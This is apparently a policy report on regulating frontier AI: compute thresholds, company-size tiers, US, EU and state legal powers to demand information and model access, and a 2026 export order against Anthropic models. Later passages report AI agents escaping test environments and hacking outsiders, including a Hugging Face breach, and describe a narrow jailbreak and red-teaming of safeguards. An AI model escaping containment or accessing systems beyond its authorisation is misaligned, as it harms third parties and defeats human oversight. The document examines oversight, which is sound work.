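The link between training compute and danger has three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. A lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Researchers have measured the first step so often that they call the pattern "scaling laws". The other two steps are less predictable, because a model's success at a particular task can jump while its loss falls smoothly, and the harm it does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend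 itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Hooker's evidence against even a crude link between compute and capability comes from models that did worse than much smaller ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Parameter counts alone exaggerate the difference in compute, because the 6*ND* formula multiplies parameters (*N*) by training tokens (*D*). Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the better model still used only roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training methods.

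OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a more striking case. Each numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a main training run a tenth the size.

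Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods at a larger scale. But most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that one of these models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A 10^26 threshold would have covered xAI's Grok-3, released the same month with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

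There is also good evidence that compute and capability are linked. Epoch AI can often infer a model's training compute from its test scores to within a factor of about two. But it had to exclude older, less efficient models, and it did not try the method on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A regulator could therefore use compute to distinguish a model trained with 10^23 operations from a contemporary trained with 10^25. However, setting safety levels mostly requires distinguishing between leading models, and compute is not a reliable way to rank two of them whose totals differ by a factor of three.

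All this evidence concerns general ability. Much less is known about how well compute predicts dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Hooker reports that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems appear far below 10^25. Hooker also finds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which specific skills will emerge at a given scale. A developer can improve one skill by adding suitable data, with hardly any effect on total compute. OpenAI gave Astra one grade for biology and another for hacking, which an evaluator could not do from a single compute total.

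Computation at run time further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A trained model can do better if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could therefore match models above it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. Ansari suggests, as a possibility rather than a measurement, that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length.

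None of the threshold rules that Ansari reviews, including the EU's, bases any duty on run-time compute. A regulator could hardly add it to the training total, because it depends on each user's budget. Astra needed 29 hours for its attack on a browser, and the same model would have seemed less dangerous to a customer who stopped it after one hour. An evaluator can account for this by testing the model at several compute budgets.

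### A fixed threshold in a moving field

Training methods improve, so any given ability takes less compute each year. Dangerous abilities therefore become possible below a fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. As a result, ordinary models begin to exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

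*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI, using its own data, expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and governments in Europe have urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026.

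One answer is to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that better methods also help whoever trains the largest models, so the most capable models will still be among those trained with the most compute, and a rising threshold would continue to cover them. Hooker proposes a similar threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a set percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures.

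A rising threshold suits a regulator that wants to spot new abilities early, but it works badly for known dangers. Epoch AI finds that abilities first seen in leading models usually appear in less than a year in models that run on a personal computer. Those small models can fall below even today's thresholds.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Under the House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary would have to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and take account of more efficient training methods. If such methods made models trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, covering them would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. The EU's rules let the Commission raise or lower the EU threshold.

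### Sorting by company size

Since compute is an unreliable guide to which models matter, a law could instead pick out the companies that are able to build dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. A company must first have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its further duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the tiers:

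| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organisation |

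Auditors already examine company accounts, which are easier to check than training logs. Distillation can keep a model below a compute threshold, but it does not reduce the developer's revenue. The tiers also count development spending on work that never becomes a product, including fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training. A company that has enough revenue and spends heavily on research therefore counts as large even if it keeps its models in-house.

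Requiring a company to meet both tests leaves a gap. A start-up that had raised $12 billion and spent it all on a model, but had not yet sold anything, would be in the lowest tier. It would not need an audit or an independent verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. The Commerce Department could still suspend the model by emergency order, but no outsider would have had to examine it first. A test based on spending alone would close the gap, but it would also cover some companies with little income to pay for a verifier, which may be why the bill requires both.

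A developer's size is an even worse guide than compute to the safety level of a particular model. A very large developer may sell a cheap model for sorting email alongside one that can break into browsers, and its revenue doesn't distinguish between them. A regulator can, however, use size to identify the companies it should watch continuously.

### What a count of operations can decide

An external body cannot use training compute to assign safety levels. Compute gives no separate grade for each danger, barely distinguishes between leading models, and misses much of what a model gains from distillation and run-time reasoning. Its defenders give it a more limited role. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to evaluate and let the evaluations determine the safeguards. Ansari regards thresholds as a useful first screen that cannot stand alone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel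 notes that the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities.

Training compute is an inexpensive filter that can be applied early, but it can miss dangerous models. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model may never be tested, while the harmless model's developer loses only some time and money. An external body should therefore set the threshold low, require little of models just above it, and have other ways to select models for examination. It could examine any model that scores above a set mark on a standard test, has very many users, or was trained on the outputs of a model already assigned a high level. The EU has a similar arrangement, under which the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold.

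Compute is most useful before any test is possible. Thieves can steal a model's weights during training, when an assessor may have nothing finished to evaluate. Heim and Koessler would let regulators base precautions on compute at this stage and drop them later if they prove unnecessary. An external body could likewise assign a very large training run a provisional level with strict security, then replace that level once it had tested the model.

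## United States powers to compel information and access

To assign safety levels in the United States, an agency would need four legal powers. A law can grant any one of them without the rest:

- Demanding information: making a developer hand over documents, training logs and test results, or answer written questions.
- Demanding use of a model: making a developer let an assessor run the model with the assessor's own prompts and tools.
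- Assigning a binding level: placing a model in a grade that fixes the safeguards it must have.
- Restricting a model: limiting who may use it, or stopping its development or release.

An agency that can demand only information sees just the tests the developer chose to run, so it may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a capability or the tests failed to elicit it. An agency that can use the model can run its own tests, but the developer may ignore the results unless the agency can also assign a level or restrict the model. An agency can restrict a model without having any of the other powers. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models that no agency had assigned a level.

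Congress has not given any agency all four powers over frontier models, so agencies have to rely on laws on defence production, exports and consumer protection. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such laws could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI, though several could support parts of one.

| Legal basis | Information | Use of a model | Binding level | Restriction |
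|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Untested | No | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Possibly, through a compulsory contract | No | Doubtful |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, in writing | Only if a company agrees in a settlement | No | Only after a breach of consumer law |
| Government contracts | Yes, from suppliers | Yes, from suppliers | Only as a term of the contract | Only for the government's own use |
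| Export control law | Yes, about controlled items | Only as a condition of a licence | A category that fixes where the model may go | Yes, for foreign users |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes, about foreign dealings | No | No | Yes, for foreign dealings |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Wilful refusal is a crime, with a penalty of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department normally uses this power to survey industries that matter to defence. According to Bullock and colleagues, as of 2024 the department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

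President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put the survey power to a new use by telling Commerce to collect ongoing reports from developers of the largest models. Developers had to describe their training runs and the security around them, state who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce had begun demanding these reports by 29 January 2024, but it published almost nothing about what it asked for.

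In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter whether they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, and whether they owned a very large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could issue a similar order.

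Critics of the 2023 order argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this argument legally dubious, and they were probably right about a duty to report, which restricts nothing. The objection is stronger against compulsory testing. Section 705 also allows the government to inspect a company's "premises or property", and government lawyers could argue that this includes running a model on the developer's servers. But an inspection must serve the Act's purposes. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a test of hacking ability would fit better than, for example, a test of a model's tendency to deceive its users. No court has ruled on the question.

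Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and complete them ahead of other work. The government could in principle order use of a model this way and have an assessor run tests with it. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. A model on general sale is hardly scarce. An unreleased model might be, but the law was designed to speed up deliveries, and ordering a company to supply an unreleased model would be an odd use of it.

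Two other parts of the Act work only with a company's consent. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and the administration has recently used it mostly for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest $42 million would help complete a gas pipeline. Title VII lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects them from antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to adopt a common scale of safety levels, but any of them could decline to join.

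The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. The change was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, which would make it even harder to use for routine testing.

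The Act's provision on voluntary agreements never expires, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the exceptions to expiry. The text of section 705 lets the president use it for two years after the Act ends, so lawyers could dispute whether it expires with the Act. An assessor that relied on section 705 could lose its clear authority after a model's training starts but before its release.

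### Consumer protection and government contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a more durable power to ask questions. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, it can order companies to answer in writing about their business and practices, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, it sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025, it asked seven companies how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It could ask a developer similar questions about how it tests whether its models can help with weapons or hacking.

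Section 6(b) lets the FTC compel documents but not access to models, and the process is slow. The FTC took a year to publish its report on the 2024 partnerships, and a leading model may have several successors in that time.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include publishing a safety framework and then ignoring it. In a settlement, a company may accept years of outside assessments or limits on a product. In 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. But the FTC has to find a breach first, and a developer can reduce the risk of FTC action by promising less. Bullock and colleagues considered the FTC a possible source of information about AI developers but an unlikely licensing authority.

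The government can ask for more when it buys a model. An agency can require test results, access for its own assessors and a minimum standard of security, and it can write a scale of safety levels into the contract. A developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and still sell the model to other customers.

Congress or the president could try to increase this leverage by requiring federal suppliers to accept testing of every model they sell. The courts have resisted comparable conditions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Lower courts blocked President Biden's order that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, because they doubted that procurement law gave him such broad authority.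 A requirement to test the government's own version of a model is legally secure, but one that covered all of the developer's models would probably face a lawsuit.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to foreign countries or foreign users. Under the "deemed export" rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

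Export control law comes nearest, among existing federal laws, to assigning levels. Commerce places controlled items in numbered categories, which help determine who needs a licence. In January 2025, it created a category for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Such a category restricts where the weights may go but does not require filters on the version that Americans use. Commerce could, however, attach security conditions, or perhaps testing, to an export licence.

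The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wider control over foreign dealings, but only after he declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest and demand records of them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed using this authority to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

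The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 exempts "informational materials", such as films and publications. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could claim the same exemption for text that a model writes. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Even read broadly, the Act does not cover a purely domestic danger, such as an American developer's model helping an American to make a weapon.

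### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. It gave a smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those it employed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official later confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

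Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what prompted the directive. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect such flaws without a jailbreak.

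Before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that every model has some narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard industry-wide would halt nearly all releases. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and when it made its statement, it had received evidence only verbally. Officials may have overreacted, or they may have known something they did not tell the company.

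Although the order covered only foreigners, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that the order also affected companies whose own software passed requests to the models, because a foreign employee might be using Fable without knowing it.

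Commerce may not have had the authority to issue the order. Since 2009, its guidance on cloud computing had generally not treated remote use of software as an export, because the customer never receives a copy. Anthropic complied, and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, leaving the question unsettled.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give foreigners access to either model, and it began to restore service the next day. It had agreed to security commitments in return for the withdrawal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

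According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He also referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches people or uses the licence does not allow. Another developer could not tell from either phrase what would get its model suspended or reinstated.

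A classification process would have separated questions that the order combined. If a level depends on the model without its safeguards, a jailbreak does not change the level, and the assessor only has to decide whether the safeguards are still good enough for it. An assessor could have given Anthropic a deadline to repair the safeguards, or restricted only the hacking functions. It would also have had to treat GPT-5.5 the same way if that model had the same dangerous ability as Anthropic's. It would have had little reason to sort users by nationality, since American criminals could use the same jailbreak.

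The export order had one advantage in that it took effect the day it arrived, whereas a process with published criteria and a right of reply could take weeks. An agency that assigned levels would therefore still need a way to act in an emergency, though it would already have a file on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set out in statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the incident clearly showed the need for a federal framework.

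### Constitutional limits on compulsory testing

Congress could give an agency the missing powers, but the Constitution would affect how the agency used them. No court has decided a case on compulsory testing of AI models, and the nearest precedents concern junkyards, hotels, pesticides and tobacco.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a vehicle junkyard without a warrant because the trade was already "closely regulated". It set three conditions for such searches:

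1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant: it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. Owners who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge. The court also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated, a category in which it had placed only four industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards.

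Courts would probably not treat frontier AI development as a closely regulated industry today, because it has no long history of government inspection, a factor courts have weighed in earlier cases. But the Supreme Court also stressed in *Patel* that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon does pose such a risk, so a detailed licensing law might eventually bring developers under the *Burger* rule, which allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses.

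An agency seldom needs that rule to test a model before release, because it knows roughly when the model will be ready and can send a written demand in advance. The developer can then ask a judge or hearing officer to narrow the demand before it risks a penalty, as *Patel* requires. Courts usually uphold a demand for records if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. Surprise matters more after release, when an inspector may want to check that customers are using the same model and filters that the assessor tested. The agency could then seek an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime and without warning the company.

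The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose information about their services, as long as it is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. Test scores and incident reports fit this description fairly well, but a company's opinion about the dangers of its own models may not. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought these reports would force the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

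A developer required to publish a statement that its own model is a catastrophic risk could make the same argument. An agency can largely avoid this problem by writing and publishing the assessment itself, because the government is then the speaker.

Testing a model is mostly conduct rather than speech, so the First Amendment should matter less there. An order to produce something new raises a harder question. Assessors often want a version of the model without its trained refusals, and the developer may not have one. When the FBI asked a court in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock a terrorist's phone, Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court decided the question. A law that entitles assessors to the versions a developer already keeps for its own tests would be legally safer than one that orders engineers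 to build a new version.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation, and trade secrets can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed health and safety data that the company had submitted in order to sell its products. The Supreme Court's decision depended on the law in force when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency would use and disclose the data, so a company that submitted data accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

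*Monsanto* suggests that if Congress makes testing compulsory, it should state in advance who will see a developer's secrets and what they may do with them. A developer whose secrets leaked despite a promise of confidentiality might then have a claim for compensation, but it could not usually stop the programme. Two later cases make *Monsanto* less helpful to the government. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of cigarettes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous. The government would therefore have its strongest case where evidence shows that a model is dangerous,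 and its weakest if it demanded secrets from every AI company.

### What the states can demand

California was the first state to regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Its law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

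*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Those checks depend mainly on documents. The law gives California no right to run a model, assign it a safety level or delay its release.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is much like California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. An early version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the state's clearest power to restrict a model. Governor Hochul and the legislature removed that ban when they aligned the law with California's.

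Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Singer and colleagues describe as a similar framework inspired by SB 53.

| State law | Information | Use of a model | Binding level | Restriction before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports, risk summaries and incidents | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frameworks, model reports and incidents | No | No | No |
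| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosures on the California pattern | Not part of that pattern | Not part of that pattern | Not part of that pattern |

State reports could help a federal assessor. If a company tells California that its internal models pose little risk, a federal agency with access to those models could test the claim. But Singer and colleagues argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and states generally have fewer specialists than the federal government.

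### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials much more information, through reports of safety incidents and annual audits. Licensed IVOs would have access at any time to a very large developer's unredacted materials, records and assessments. According to Rep. Trahan's office, breaking these rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The office's list of what an IVO may see does not include a right to run the model, so a developer could argue that it must share its test results but need not let the IVO use the model.

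The bill would also create a power to restrict models by emergency order. That would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had used the wrong statute. Commerce could have replied that it was acting on diversion risks, a separate ground.

No official would gain the power to assign levels. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could come close to doing so by writing minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, such as requiring every framework to use the same capability thresholds. But the sponsors describe this power as narrow, and each developer would still decide whether its own model had crossed a threshold.

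To cover all four powers, Congress would have to add a right for the assessor to use the model and its safeguards, and require an agency to place the model on a published scale. The precedents suggest also including a hearing before any penalty for refusing access, and rules fixed in advance for handling trade secrets. None of this looks constitutionally impossible, but it would be politically difficult, because even the present bill has made little progress.

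The House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and had taken no further action by early September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that even the eleven AI bills that had left committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

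One obstacle is that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

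The White House wants to go further, arguing that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reported. LawAI, writing about the bill's June forerunner, the Great American AI Act, wanted narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office mentions no time limit for the FRONTIER Act.

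Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a model released in California is available in New York the same day. But the bill as introduced would probably stop states from requiring outside assessment of safety levels, and it would not give any federal agency the power to assign them.

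## Legal powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

EU law requires developers to answer the European Commission's questions and let it test their models, or face fines. The UK relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In China, a company cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its safety file.

| Power | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
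| Demanding information | Yes | Only by consent | Yes |
| Demanding use of a model | Yes, but doubtful before release | Only by consent, often before release | Yes, for public services |
| Assigning a binding level | Two grades, based mostly on training compute | No | No, a service passes or fails |
| Restricting a model | Yes | No | Yes |

### The EU's powers, step by step

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the EU AI Office exercises them. Four articles of the AI Act set them out:

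1. **Questions (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Its request for access has to give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
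3. **Orders (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** A developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

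Under the text in force, given on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can go straight to testing when it is investigating systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model, and access to source code. Under the implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, access may also extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that a developer cannot hinder a test by responding slowly. It can also require the developer to turn off logs that would show what the testers were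 doing.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This could count against the most experienced private evaluators, many of whom work for developers.

The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A rich developer might be willing to pay that to keep a valuable model on sale, but paying would not release it from an order to withdraw the model.

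The Commission cannot use these powers to divide models into more than the two grades in Articles 51 and 52. After an evaluation, it could order a developer to add particular safeguards to one model, which would have much the same effect as assigning that model a level. But it would have to justify each order separately, and two similar models could end up with different requirements.

### How the Commission has used its powers

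Before August 2026, the Commission could test a model only if the developer offered access. OpenAI offered access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access to the model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

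The Commission sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the questions to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

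OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer questioning because their agents had left test environments over the summer and hacked outsiders. Besides the Hugging Face breach, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers include whether their models run in environments they cannot escape.

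黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, reported from Taiwan that each company has received two requests and answered both. The second request was for the number of such incidents, the number that had affected the EU, and the changes the company had made to its risk assessments. The last replies arrived on 24 November, and the Commission has declined to publish the number of incidents.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law. In these two cases it has used only the first of its four powers, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.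 The questioning has also been slow relative to releases. OpenAI released Astra ten days after the first requests went out, and the second round of answers arrived almost twelve weeks after that.

### Whether the EU's powers reach an unreleased model

The AI Act does not require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). A developer could therefore argue that Article 92 does not give the Commission access to a model that is still being tested.

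Whether the Act applies to the escaped agents is disputed. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not cover development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as having been put into service was "a bit of a stretch". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and says the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

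Scannell's position fits the wording of the Act better. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a user or for the developer's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into the company was not their intended purpose.

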